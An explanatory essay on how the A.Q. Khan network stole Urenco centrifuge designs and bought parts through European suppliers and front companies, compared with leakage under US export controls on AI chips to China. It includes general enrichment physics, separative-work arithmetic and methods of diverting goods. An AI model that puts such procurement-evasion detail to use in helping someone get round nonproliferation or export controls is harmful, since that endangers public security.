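# The A.Q. Khan network and the leakage of chip technology

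## Gas centrifuges, AI chips and the controls on both

Abdul Qadeer Khan (1936–2021) was a Pakistani metallurgist. In the early 1970s he worked at a Dutch laboratory that did contract work for the Dutch partner in Urenco, the British, Dutch and German consortium that enriches uranium for power stations. He copied designs for its gas centrifuges, returned to Pakistan in 1975, and used the designs and his European contacts to build the plant that made the fuel for the country's first atomic bomb. From the late 1980s he and his suppliers sold the same technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. They also made an offer to Iraq, which declined because it feared a sting, according to *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008). The trade lasted until 2003, when Libya gave up its weapons programme. The engineers, traders and workshops who took part are usually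 called the "A.Q. Khan network", though most of them were businesses filling orders and few would have called themselves members of a network.

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of the processors used to train and run large AI models, and of the machines that make those processors. Some of this hardware has reached Chinese firms anyway. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) quotes the researcher Haydn Belfield, who saw in the American rules the start of "a de facto non-proliferation regime" for the most advanced AI chips. If he is right, the Khan network is the obvious precedent for how such a regime leaks, though how good a precedent it is depends on the details of both technologies and the laws around them.

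### Uranium enrichment and the centrifuge

Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent U-235, the isotope that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is the heavier U-238. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 percent U-235, and a weapon needs about 90 percent. Raising the share of U-235, called enrichment, is hard because the two isotopes are chemically almost identical, so a plant has to separate them by a mass difference of about one percent.

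Wood and colleagues describe making fissile material as the most difficult step in building a nuclear weapon. A state can breed plutonium in a reactor or enrich uranium, and a bomb design is useless without one of these materials.

A gas centrifuge is a hollow cylinder that spins very fast. Operators feed in uranium hexafluoride, a compound that turns to gas when warmed. The spin presses the heavier molecules a little harder against the wall, and a slow circulation inside the cylinder carries the lighter ones to one end and the heavier ones to the other. The centrifuge puts out a product slightly richer in U-235 than the feed and a waste stream, called the tails, that is slightly poorer. Because one machine enriches the uranium only slightly and in small amounts, engineers pipe many together into a cascade, in series to raise the enrichment and in parallel to raise the quantity.

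The number of stages a plant needs depends on the separation factor, which is the ratio of U-235 to U-238 in the product divided by the same ratio in the waste. Wood and colleagues put it at 1.2 to 1.5 for a typical centrifuge. In gaseous diffusion, the older method, compressors push the gas through porous barriers, and the separation factor is at most 1.004. Enriching natural uranium to 90 percent U-235 raises the ratio of U-235 to U-238 more than a thousandfold. Even first-generation centrifuges do that in 30 to 40 stages, while a diffusion plant needs thousands.

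Engineers rate machines and plants in separative work units (SWU), which measure the effort of separation, not the energy it takes. If a plant takes in a mass F of feed and turns out P of product and W of waste, with U-235 fractions x_F, x_P and x_W, the separative work is P·V(x_P) + W·V(x_W) − F·V(x_F), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x/(1 − x)]. The function V, which the physicist Paul Dirac derived, is zero for an even mixture and grows as the mixture gets purer in either isotope. Urenco's early machines did about 1 SWU a year or less, and by 2004 its best were approaching 100, according to Jack Boureston's history of the centrifuge in the trade journal NEI Magazine. The documents Khan saw in 1974 described machines of perhaps 2 to 5 SWU a year. The technology he left with was good enough to enrich uranium for a bomb, though Urenco would soon outgrow it.

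A centrifuge plant is also much easier to hide than the older diffusion plant. A diffusion plant runs hundreds or thousands of large compressors and, by Wood and colleagues' figures, draws about 10,000 watts per square metre of floor. A centrifuge plant draws about 160, roughly as much as a catering business, which is too little for infrared cameras to pick out. It fits in an ordinary industrial building. Most of its pipes run below atmospheric pressure, so very little gas escapes. Inspectors would have to take air samples within a few kilometres of the plant to detect it, and they would not know where to look.

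Supply is also hard to control. A centrifuge is made of small parts, and a good precision workshop can make many of them without learning what they are for. The rotor and bearings are harder to make, so the machine is not easy to build. But Boureston judges that centrifuges need little maintenance once a country has got through the early difficulties, and that a state with a limited industrial base might manage them sooner than the alternatives.

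Governments also cannot simply ban centrifuges, because they are the cheapest way to make reactor fuel. Yet a plant sized for one commercial reactor could instead make enough highly enriched uranium for dozens of weapons a year. Wood and colleagues agree with diplomats that most countries would do better to buy enrichment on the world market, but they find the argument weak. Even at triple the market price, home enrichment adds less than 10 percent to the cost of nuclear power, a modest premium for a government worried about being cut off. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear sites, relies on detecting misuse early enough for other states to react. Early detection is difficult because centrifuge plants are quick to convert and easy to conceal, so preventing misuse depends more on stopping the equipment from arriving.

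### The chip supply chain

An AI chip is a processor with thousands of small arithmetic units working in parallel, which suits the enormous matrix multiplications used in training and running AI models. Nvidia dominates the market, and AMD is its main American rival. Neither owns a chip factory. They send their designs, in effect sets of files, to a foundry, a company whose factories (fabs) make chips to other firms' designs. The foundry for the leading AI chips is nearly always TSMC of Taiwan. The foundry prints the circuits on a silicon wafer, which is then cut into dies, the bare pieces of silicon that carry the circuits. TSMC or a specialist packaging firm mounts the dies beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, most of which comes from South Korea, and seals everything into a package.

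Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro put the packaged chips into machines, often eight to a server. Some servers go straight to the big cloud companies. Others pass through distributors and resellers, sometimes several in a row, before reaching a data centre. The data centre's operator may use the machines itself or rent them out over the internet. The chip designer may never deal with the company that uses its chips, and a reseller may know little more than what the customer wrote on the order.

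The foundry depends on equipment makers. The finest chip patterns require EUV lithography, which prints with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch firm ASML sells the machines for it. American and Japanese companies, among them Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron, supply much of the equipment that deposits, etches and inspects the layers. So very few companies supply the equipment at the start of the chain, but almost anyone with a registered company and a line of credit can trade in servers at the end of it.

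Ansari sums up why policy researchers like computing hardware as a point of control. Large training runs need physical sites that use a great deal of power, so outsiders can detect them. A government can cut a buyer off from advanced chips. And officials can count arithmetic operations as a rough proxy for what an AI system can do. But AI chips are dual-use goods, with both civilian and military uses, even more than centrifuges are. The same server can work on missile aerodynamics or shopping recommendations, and a customs officer cannot tell which by inspecting it.

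### How export licensing works

Under export controls, a government publishes a list of goods, software and technical data, and requires a license to send listed items to certain destinations. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system for dual-use goods. It classifies AI chips under the number 3A090 and the computers that contain them under 4A090, and uses performance thresholds to decide which chips are covered.

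The controls depend on the buyer as well as the item. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations. Exports to them need a licence, which BIS usually refuses. A catch-all control also requires a licence for unlisted goods when the exporter knows or suspects a forbidden use. US jurisdiction continues to apply after goods leave the country. A trader in Malaysia who resells a controlled server to China is making a re-export and needs a US licence, just as a seller in California would. The foreign direct product rule can extend this requirement to goods that a foreign company made abroad using American technology.

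The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) states in advance how it will review licence applications. An applicant should expect a refusal under a presumption of denial, while officials weigh the particular sale under case-by-case review. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 chip from the first policy to the second for customers in China. The exporter has to certify that the sale will not make American buyers wait longer for their chips, and that its shipments of the model to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States. The Chinese customer must screen the people who use the chips remotely, and an independent American laboratory must test samples before export. BIS kept the presumption of denial for re-exports and for Chinese companies' sites in other countries, so on paper a Chinese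 firm had a better chance of a licence for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Singapore.

These controls rely on what buyers declare. A buyer who expects a refusal can use a front company, which buys in its own name to hide the real customer, or route the order through a transshipment hub, a trading centre where goods can change destination on the way. Both are methods of diversion, which means sending goods to a user or a use other than the one declared to the seller or the licensing authority. Ansari argues that the chip controls depend on abilities they do not themselves provide, such as verifying who has a chip after the sale or noticing when it moves on through a third country. This is slightly too strong, because BIS reserves the right to check an applicant's certifications by any method it chooses and sends officers to inspect buyers abroad. But those officers can only inspect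 buyers and sites they know about.

For a long time, export controls largely did not cover renting chips remotely. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS concluded in January 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network did not fall under the export regulations. A company in China could therefore rent time on chips abroad that it could not have imported. In November 2026, BIS began requiring a licence for large-scale rentals of this kind. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the agency now also makes contestable claims about whether some earlier arrangements were lawful.

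### A treaty on one side, a statute on the other

The nuclear rules rest on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. Its parties may supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for processing it, to a state without nuclear weapons only if the material comes under IAEA safeguards. In 1974 a group of supplier states, the Zangger Committee, published a list of the items covered by this rule. India tested a nuclear device the same year, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, and the main exporters decided to go further. They became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group and published common guidelines in 1978. The guidelines are not binding under international law, and each member applies them through its own licensing office. The group added a list of dual-use goods only in 1992, after inspectors had seen how much ordinary industrial equipment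 Iraq had bought for its weapons programme.

Under the treaty, states without the bomb gave up the right to it and accepted inspections, in exchange for help with peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of eventual disarmament by the states that had it. Wood and colleagues note that many governments came to think the deal unfair, and that some have presented their centrifuges as a protest against it. Still, the suppliers can appeal to the treaty. Pakistan never joined it, but Iran, Libya and North Korea had all done so before they bought from Khan.

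China has made no comparable promise about AI chips. The American controls rest mainly on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets BIS change its regulations without the notice and public comment that US agencies normally have to allow. The Netherlands and Japan have also required licences for advanced chipmaking equipment since 2023, but no treaty or inspectorate backs any of these controls. Washington can therefore tighten or loosen its rules overnight, and it has done both.

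### What could legally go to China, and when

- October 2022: BIS required licences for the strongest AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, and for advanced chipmaking equipment. Nvidia brought out the A800 and H800, cut-down versions that it could still sell in China without a licence.
- October 2023: BIS redrew the thresholds to catch the A800 and H800. Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under the new ones.
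- December 2024: BIS tightened the rules on chipmaking equipment and foreign-made products in a further rule, the Federal Register's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The H20 stayed legal.
- January 2025: the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme in tiers. In May the Trump administration said that it would not enforce it. The restrictions on China stayed in place.
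- April 2025: the US government told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence, which stopped the sales. It changed course in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to hand over 15 percent of its H20 revenue from China in return for licences.
- December 2025: President Trump announced on the 8th that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20 though a generation behind Nvidia's main Blackwell line. The government's share this time was 25 percent, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*.
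- January 2026: the case-by-case policy took effect on the 15th for the H200, AMD's MI325X and anything weaker. More powerful chips remained under a presumption of denial.

The January policy was still the basis for H200 licences in late November 2026, and Commerce had used it generously. According to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, House Foreign Affairs Committee figures show that Commerce approved 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, out of more than 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, which the Pentagon lists as linked to the Chinese military, accounted for 272,000 of the approved chips, or about 31 percent. Chris McGuire, a former US official, said this called into question whether Commerce had done any serious security review. Stanciuc relays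 a report in The Information, based on unnamed sources, that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler had pressed staff to approve H200 sales, sometimes over other departments' objections.

Far fewer chips seem to have arrived than were approved. Kessler told Congress in July that exports so far had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). By then the obstacle was largely Beijing. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes the first deliveries, which went to ByteDance and Tencent in August under import licences that China had begun to issue one at a time. Each company had to keep most of its American allowance outside the mainland, and chips piled up in Hong Kong.

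Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's family to China in its third quarter, then stopped and left such sales out of its forecast, according to *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg story in the Deccan Chronicle. The H200 can lawfully go to China with a licence, but as of November Nvidia was sending none. Shipping one without a licence remains an offence, as it was before the policy changed.

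### Four things that can leak

Both technologies can get out in four forms: finished goods, components, production equipment and knowledge. They differ in what the recipient can do next.

Finished goods work more or less on arrival, but the buyer has to get more when they wear out or become outdated. Libya told the IAEA that in 1997 it received 20 assembled P-1 centrifuges. The P-1 was Pakistan's first model and had an aluminium rotor. The later P-2 had a steel one, and both descended from European designs. The equivalent in the chip trade is a packaged AI chip or a server full of them.

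Components are useful only to a buyer who can turn them into a finished product. The IAEA reported in 2003 that Iran had acquired about 2,000 centrifuge components and some subassemblies from abroad. Libya bought most of the parts for another 200 P-1 machines. The most important chip components are dies and high-bandwidth memory. A company that can package processors but cannot make good enough dies gains a great deal if a foreign foundry makes them.

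Recipients of production equipment hope to stop buying altogether. Libya imported the contents of a large precision machine shop to make its own centrifuges, but NEI Magazine reports that inspectors found all of it in unopened boxes in January 2004. A lithography machine in a Chinese fab is also production equipment, but the fab already has people who know how to run one.

Rented computing fits none of the four very well, since the chips stay where they are and the customer takes away only the results.

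Knowledge includes drawings, manuals and software, which anyone can copy, and tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn through practice and from one another and that documents do not fully convey. Knowledge weighs nothing, and a supplier who shares it still has it. It is the hardest kind of help to judge from outside, because the same help can produce quite different results. Iraq's centrifuge programme began in 1987 and floundered until several disaffected German engineers helped. The Iraqis then built a modified version of an old Urenco design and were testing it shortly before the war of January 1991. Libya also had a European expert but, by its own account, never got a centrifuge to work.

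## Pakistan: stolen designs and parts bought in Europe

Unlike Iraq and Libya, Pakistan did not have to look for Europeans who would help it, because Khan was working inside the European programme before his government decided to build centrifuges.

### Khan at FDO

FDO, an Amsterdam laboratory and contractor to Urenco's Dutch partner, Ultra-Centrifuge Nederland (UCN), hired Khan in May 1972. His professors recommended him, and the head of FDO's metallurgy department knew him from their student days at Delft. Under Urenco's rules, a recruit from outside the three partner countries needed approval from a joint committee of their governments before handling the classified material that was routine at FDO. *Peddling Peril*, by the nuclear analyst David Albright, draws on a secret report that Dutch officials wrote in 1979 to describe how the firm avoided this requirement. FDO said that Khan would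 do only metallurgical research and would see only papers classified below the level that needed the committee's approval. His supporters there added that he had lived in Europe for eleven years and wanted to stay, though nobody later checked whether he had applied for citizenship. The BVD, the Dutch domestic security service, found nothing suspicious, and the Ministry of Economic Affairs cleared him for low-level Dutch information.

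The limits on Khan's clearance lasted about a week. *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005) dates his first visit to the enrichment plant at Almelo, near the German border, to 8 May 1972. He had no clearance for the site, but his employers let him go back many times. Colleagues liked Khan, who brought them small presents from his holidays in Pakistan, and they came to treat him as the materials expert for the whole Dutch project. In late 1974 UCN needed German centrifuge documents translated into Dutch. Khan, who knew both languages, spent 16 days on them, unsupervised, in the "brain box", the staff's name for a temporary building beside the plant. A veteran of the programme told NEI Magazine that UCN was in a hurry to set up the German machine in the Netherlands, which may be why nobody objected.

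By Albright's account, Khan obtained detailed designs of two Dutch centrifuges, the CNOR and SNOR, and of the German G-2. He also learned a good deal about the 4-M, a more advanced Dutch machine. He took packets of classified drawings home. His wife translated other documents with FDO's consent, though she had no security clearance. According to the Dutch Interior Ministry's *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021), Frits Veerman, FDO's technical photographer, later told Dutch officials that Khan had asked him in mid-1975 to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's house.

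It is less certain when Khan became a spy. By his own account, he wrote to Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto after India's nuclear test of May 1974 and offered his services. Bhutto wrote "He seems to be talking sense" in the margin. S.A. Butt, a science official at the Pakistani embassy in Brussels, confirmed that Khan worked on centrifuges, and Khan met Bhutto over the Christmas holidays. Early in 1975 Munir Ahmad Khan, head of the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission, recommended a secret centrifuge programme. Urenco officials suspected that Pakistan had recruited Khan earlier. Their best evidence was that a UCN employee visited suppliers in Germany and Switzerland in 1974 and found that Khan had already been making inquiries there. But if that visit came after May, it would fit Khan's account just as well, and the Dutch investigators of 1979 thought it unlikely that Pakistan had planted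 him.

In October 1975 UCN officials overheard Khan asking suppliers suspicious questions at a nuclear trade fair in Basel. FDO moved him to less sensitive work. On 15 December he left for Pakistan with his family, supposedly on holiday, and resigned by letter the next month. According to Laufer, he had copies of blueprints and the contact details of nearly 100 companies that supplied centrifuge parts and materials.

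Pakistan's P-1 centrifuge was most probably based on a Dutch design, though accounts differ. The Dutch inquiry concluded that Pakistan had copied the CNOR/SNOR. Albright agrees, and says the atomic energy commission chose a Dutch design because it was considerably easier to build than the German ones. *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2006) reports that when inspectors first saw Iran's centrifuges in February 2003, they recognised a modified Dutch design. Iran's machines came from the P-1, so this supports a Dutch origin. Laufer instead derives the P-1 from a German machine, the G-1, and NEI Magazine notes that Western intelligence agencies and some people close to Urenco did the same. The P-2, which followed in the 1980s, came from the German G-2.

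### Shopping for parts

No government would have sold Pakistan a centrifuge plant, but Khan realized he could buy the parts and equipment separately, since Urenco itself relied on outside contractors for them. Butt took charge of the buying, which began while Khan was still at FDO.

Pakistan's first attempts to buy parts revealed that it was using stolen information, because only Urenco's own partners should have been asking for such things. In August 1975 Butt telephoned Emerson Electric Industrial Controls, an American-owned company, about high-frequency inverters, which supply a centrifuge's motor with current at a precise frequency to keep its speed steady. He said he worked for the Belgian nuclear company Belgo-Nucléaire. Emerson became suspicious because a Dutch firm had developed that type of inverter specially for Urenco and the Belgians had no known use for it, and the news reached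 UCN. That autumn the French company Metalimphy received an order from the embassy in Brussels and could see that the specification came from a particular UCN report.

Later purchases went through people who could make inquiries with less risk. The most important in the Netherlands was Henk Slebos, a friend of Khan's from Delft. *Project Butter Factory*, by the arms-trade researcher Frank Slijper (2007), reconstructs his career. Slebos had been commercial director of a metalworking firm that supplied UCN. The firm dismissed him in 1976 after Urenco's managers repeatedly complained that he was turning up in places where he had no reason to be. He flew to Pakistan late that year and sold Khan electronics, metals, machine tools and much else for decades afterwards.

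The biggest known Dutch deal was for steel tubes. Late in 1975 Khan asked Van Doorne's Transmissie (VDT), which made steel parts for UCN, whether it could produce tubes for one of his "connections". The tubes were the raw material for bellows, flexible sections that let long rotors pass safely through the vibrations of starting up. VDT drew up a proposal and heard nothing more for a while. It then shipped 6,200 tubes to Pakistan between November 1976 and September 1979, with Slebos as a middleman. Customs at Schiphol airport stopped another 300. (A cable from the U.S. Embassy in The Hague, *The Khan Affair* (1980), gives 6,500 as the figure reported to the Dutch parliament, the sum of the two.) The tubes needed further shaping. Slebos's old employer refused the job and reported him to UCN's security staff. A French company, also a UCN subcontractor, accepted it, and two visiting UCN employees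 came across the tubes in its workshop in February 1979.

Prosecutors took VDT to court and lost. In 1984 the judges found no proof that the tubes had been developed specifically for centrifuges, and held that a possible use in centrifuges was not enough. VDT's managers had believed that the tubes would go into centrifuges. Slijper adds that the Ministry of Economic Affairs had known about the deal from the start.

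Dutch export law controlled only listed items, and most of what Khan needed was too ordinary to be on the list. In 1985 Slebos applied to export 10,000 small steel balls, describing them as bicycle parts. Officials knew that such balls could serve as centrifuge bearings and proposed adding them to the control list, but for some reason the change never went through. They told Slebos that he didn't need a licence, but reserved the right to warn off his suppliers. The Netherlands had no catch-all control, which can cover unlisted goods, until 1996. Even then officials had to suspect a shipment before they could stop it, and customs and intelligence officers came to think that Slebos placed enormous orders for hardware-shop goods partly to hide the few items that mattered.

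Front companies provided an address outside Pakistan when a seller might hesitate over a Pakistani one. In 1981 the electronics firm Philips sold equipment worth 800,000 guilders to OPAK Intertrade, a Swiss letterbox company that Slebos had set up. OPAK resold it to PAK Chemical in Islamabad, a cover for Khan's project. Slebos's tax adviser then created another shell company, in London, to receive further Philips goods. Dutch and British authorities found out but took no action against Philips.

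### Drawings or suppliers

Khan gave much of the credit to the suppliers. He wrote that his contacts with European manufacturers were "an invaluable asset", and that the project would have died very early if Pakistan had first had to build the industry to make the parts. He had a motive to emphasize these contacts, because having them was legal and he maintained that he had stolen nothing sensitive.

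The rest of the record mostly supports him, though. Pakistan's factories could not make the special metals or work them accurately enough, so a full set of drawings alone would have been of little use there. Urenco's contractors had made these parts before, and their customers bought that tacit knowledge along with the goods. When Khan described the tubes he wanted, for example, VDT's drawing office turned his details into a production drawing.

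Pakistan also needed the drawings, because nobody can order a hundred different components without knowing what they are and how they fit together. Dutch officials concluded that Khan's theft saved Pakistan considerable time in setting up a pilot plant, according to Kernenergie in Nederland, a Dutch site on the history of nuclear power. The drawings also let Pakistan choose the easier machine. If Khan had left with only the list of suppliers, his government would have faced years of design work before it could order parts.

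Even so, the list was probably worth more to Pakistan. Some centrifuge design was already in the open literature, but the names of firms able to make the parts and willing to sell them were harder to find. The list also stayed useful long after the drawings had been superseded. Albright and Hinderstein judged in 2006, three decades after Khan's return, that Pakistan's weapons programme still depended on foreign spare parts, special materials and instruments. European governments could not get the drawings back, but they could have warned Urenco's contractors in January 1976. The Dutch did not investigate what Khan had taken.

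### What the suppliers said

Slebos defended himself by saying he had delivered "all kinds of things that were not forbidden to deal in". In 2005, on trial for later shipments, he admitted supplying enrichment equipment but still denied that the exports were illegal, according to AFP's *Dutch Businessman Defends Nuclear Exports To Pakistan* (2005). He also gave political reasons for helping Pakistan get a bomb. But in 1985 he had told a court that he carried on after an official warned him in 1980 because he was short of money and thought he risked only a fine. He also told the court he had known since early 1977 that the goods were for enriching uranium, supposedly for a reactor in Karachi.

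He had judged the risk correctly. In 1983 customs caught him sending an American oscilloscope to Pakistan without a licence. He was sentenced to a year in prison, but an appeals court reduced this to a six-month suspended sentence and a fine of 20,000 guilders. In December 2005 a court sentenced him to another year, with eight months suspended, for the later shipments. An appeals court raised this to 18 months in 2009, with six suspended, as the Dutch campaign group Stop Wapenhandel records in *Dr. A.Q. Khan Case*.

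FDO continued selling to its former employee. In 1979 it had Pakistani orders for vacuum and measuring equipment worth 1.3 million guilders. Khan arranged three trips to Pakistan for FDO's sales manager, Kuys, who said he consulted the BVD before and after each one and went with its permission. If that is true, the security service was letting a centrifuge contractor do business with Khan to learn what he was buying.

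Peter Griffin, a British trader, objected to the word "network" because, he said, the suppliers were competitors. He said someone in Pakistan would pass his quotation to Slebos, who then bid about 5 percent less. His account is evidence against a conspiracy led by Khan, though it doesn't excuse the trade. It also helps explain why stopping one supplier did so little, since there was usually another who wanted the order.

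### From first enrichment to a bomb's worth

Khan worked at the atomic energy commission for the first half of 1976 and quarrelled with it. In July Bhutto gave him his own organisation, the Engineering Research Laboratory, with full control of enrichment. Its plant was at Kahuta, near Islamabad. The laboratory first enriched uranium on 4 April 1978, 28 months after Khan had left Amsterdam.

Getting from there to weapons material took much longer. Khan later claimed that Kahuta was producing weapons-grade uranium by 1982, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. His claims about his own achievements are not fully reliable, and Laufer estimates that Pakistan had enough for one weapon in the mid-1980s. Khan was a capable metallurgist with working designs, proven suppliers, generous funding and a prime minister's protection, yet he needed six years by his own count to produce weapons-grade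 uranium, and closer to ten to accumulate enough for a bomb. The theft shortened the job but still left plenty of time for other governments to interfere.

Once the plant worked, it was large enough to produce uranium for weapons. Western agencies estimated before 1992 that Pakistan could do 9,000 to 15,000 separative work units (SWU) a year. By the separative-work formula, a kilogram of 90 percent enriched uranium takes about 190 SWU if the waste holds 0.3 percent U-235. That capacity would yield roughly 45 to 80 kilograms a year, enough for two to five weapons at the 15 to 20 kilograms that Albright gives for a crude one.

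Pakistan's government admitted to enrichment research but said it was for reactors. Time's *How another country is joining the nuclear club* reported that the government also denied that Khan existed. When the French ambassador came too close to the site, half a dozen unidentified men beat him with clubs and broke one of his front teeth.

### The missed chances

Laufer writes that Dutch intelligence began watching Khan soon after he joined FDO because he kept asking about technical matters outside his own work. In 1975 Veerman made two anonymous calls to FDO's parent company to report a foreign colleague, but nothing seems to have come of them. In September 1976 he told the company's directors what he knew, with a BVD officer present. The following year he showed FDO a letter in which Khan asked him for photographs of secret material. According to a 1979 BVD report, a director told Veerman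 that the letter could be dangerous for the firm and would be better burned. FDO dismissed him in 1978, citing a lack of work. In 2020 the Dutch whistleblowers' authority found that his reports had probably led to his dismissal.

The Dutch Interior Ministry quotes Veerman's biographer, Dirk van Delft, who doubts that listening to Veerman would have stopped Khan but thinks that better intelligence work might have. The dates partly support him, because Veerman's detailed report came nine months after Khan had gone. Veerman later said he had warned his superiors earlier, but the investigators of 1979 dated his first warning to September 1976.

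The best opportunity to stop Khan was in the autumn of 1975, when UCN had connected him to the suspicious orders and he was still in Amsterdam. Ruud Lubbers, the economics minister, decided against an immediate arrest and had the BVD follow him. Its agents found no clear evidence of espionage. Lubbers later said he had worried that Urenco's secrets might reach its American and Japanese competitors, and had not really been thinking about proliferation. After Khan left, the Dutch did not tell Britain or Germany about the breach, though the Urenco treaty obliged them to.

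Lubbers has also said that the Americans asked the Dutch in 1975 and again in 1986 not to arrest Khan, so that they could follow him and see whom he dealt with. Laufer repeats the claim as fact, though he dates the requests to the late 1970s and early 1980s. The 1975 request is hard to believe. The CIA's station chief in the Netherlands that year told Albright that he had never heard Khan's name and had no means of following him. Declassified papers published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, show that the CIA and the State Department discovered the centrifuge project only in 1978. Lubbers also had a reason to want the Americans to share the blame. The 1986 request is more plausible, since by then Washington knew a great deal about Khan and was doing little about it. But Richard Barlow, a CIA analyst who followed Pakistan's programme from the mid-1980s,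 remembers constant American complaints to the Dutch about both Khan and Slebos.

Dutch prosecutors announced a criminal inquiry into Khan in February 1981 but issued no arrest warrant, because Pakistan would not have handed him over (Kernenergie in Nederland's *Urenco/UCN Almelo*). On 14 November 1983 an Amsterdam court convicted him of espionage in his absence and sentenced him to four years. In 1985 he had the conviction overturned on the ground that he had never received a proper summons. Prosecutors then dropped the case because they could not serve him a summons in Pakistan or recover the documents he had taken. The criminal file has since disappeared, and the state archives inspectorate thinks officials probably destroyed it under the normal rules.

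The United States was slow to discover the programme but at first reacted firmly. In November 1978 it and Britain asked the other members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group to deny Pakistan sensitive equipment, and the Americans made about 300 such approaches over the next three years. In April 1979 the United States cut off economic and military aid to Pakistan, as American law required. Gerard Smith, the American ambassador who toured European capitals in November 1979, found "little enthusiasm" among the allies for a tougher line, according to documents that DNA India reported on.

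A month later the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the United States needed Pakistan to supply the Afghan resistance. CIA analysts reported that Pakistani officials now thought Washington "reconciled" to a Pakistani bomb. American officials kept objecting. In July 1982 President Reagan sent Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, to tell Pakistan's military ruler, Zia-ul-Haq, of "incontrovertible intelligence" about what Pakistan's buyers were doing (Wilson Center, *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*). But the administration would not carry out its threats. According to an AFP report in Dawn, Reagan exempted Pakistan from a law requiring sanctions although officials knew the country was moving towards nuclear weapons, and the aid continued until 1990, soon after the Soviet withdrawal. In 1984 customs agents in Houston arrested a Pakistani,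 Nazir Ahmed Vaid, for trying to smuggle out krytrons, fast switches that can trigger a nuclear weapon. His only punishment was deportation. An official at the US arms control agency suggested that the State Department might have influenced the outcome for fear of upsetting Pakistan (Burr, 2015, *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985*).

### From buying to selling

By the mid-1980s Khan's laboratory was moving from the P-1 centrifuge to the P-2, which could spin about twice as fast. This left it with P-1 machines and parts that it no longer wanted. Khan was also ordering far more components than Pakistan needed, about twice as many according to the reports Laufer relies on. The surplus gave him something to sell, but over-ordering alone does not prove that he planned to export, because centrifuges break and a buyer who expects an embargo has good reason to stockpile.

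He also had the means to sell it. Albright and Hinderstein, in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks*, describe how he and his associates gradually turned their import operation into an export business, both for profit and to bring their foreign partners more work. They already had a route through Dubai, which had been a transshipment hub for Pakistan's own purchases since the late 1970s (Mishra (2006), in *Closure of the Pakistan-Based A. Q. Khan Network Case*). Many of the people were also already in place. Gotthard Lerch, for instance, had worked in the 1970s and early 1980s for Leybold Heraeus, a German vacuum-equipment firm that was a major supplier to Pakistan, and investigators later accused him of seeking centrifuge parts for Libya. Slebos denied that he had ever worked for Khan's other customers.

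From 1987 the laboratory published technical papers on centrifuges, with details that Western governments would have classified. Albright and Hinderstein think the papers may also have served as advertising. Accounts differ on whether Khan approached his first customers or they approached him, but Iran was receiving help by 1987. Laufer writes that Western intelligence services did not notice that Khan had begun supplying others because they assumed everything he bought was for Pakistan. Parts for resale came from the same kind of supplier as parts for Kahuta, and the orders would not have shown the difference.

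## Iran and North Korea: sample machines and drawings, finished at home

Iran and North Korea each bought part of a centrifuge programme from Khan and made the rest themselves. Iran's purchases are fairly well documented, because IAEA inspectors spent years questioning Iranian officials and Khan's middlemen and swabbing equipment for traces of uranium. Nobody has been able to do the same in North Korea. Much of what outsiders believe about its purchases comes from Khan himself and from Pervez Musharraf, the general who ruled Pakistan from 1999 to 2008, and both had reasons to slant their accounts.

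### The offer of 1987

Iran's atomic energy organisation started its centrifuge work in 1985 by searching the published literature, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2004). Western companies had dropped their nuclear contracts after the 1979 revolution, and Iran had little success getting reactors and fuel plants from several other countries. Iranian officials later told the IAEA that they then decided to buy enrichment technology on the black market. The head of the organisation put the plan in a confidential letter of 28 February 1987 to the prime minister, who endorsed it five days later (IAEA, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, 2007).

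The first contacts were probably earlier. *The Secret Treachery of A.Q. Khan* (Pollack, 2012) dates them to 1985 and traces them to employees of Khan's German supplier Leybold-Heraeus. According to a statement by Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004), B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who handled much of Khan's shipping, alleged that Heinz Mebus, a German engineer who had died by then, took part in talks about centrifuge designs in 1984 or 1985.

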